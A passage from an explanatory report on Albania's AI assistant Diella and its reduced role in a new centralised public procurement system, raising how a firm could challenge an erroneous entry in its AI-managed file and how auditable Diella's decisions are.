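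On the same day, the government presented a new system of centralised procurement, with Diella appearing by video. A specialised public body will buy for state institutions, and AI will analyse risks and prepare documents (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026)). Diella will also manage a virtual file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it (24 ore, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)). These are supporting tasks, whereas Diella was supposed to take charge of every tender as minister.

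If the file on a building firm showed a tax debt that the firm had already paid, the firm could still lose a contract worth millions. It would have to bring its complaint against the purchasing body. To win, it would need to know what the file contained, who had entered the debt and whether an official had checked it. The government promised in August that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but did not fully explain how it would oversee tenders.
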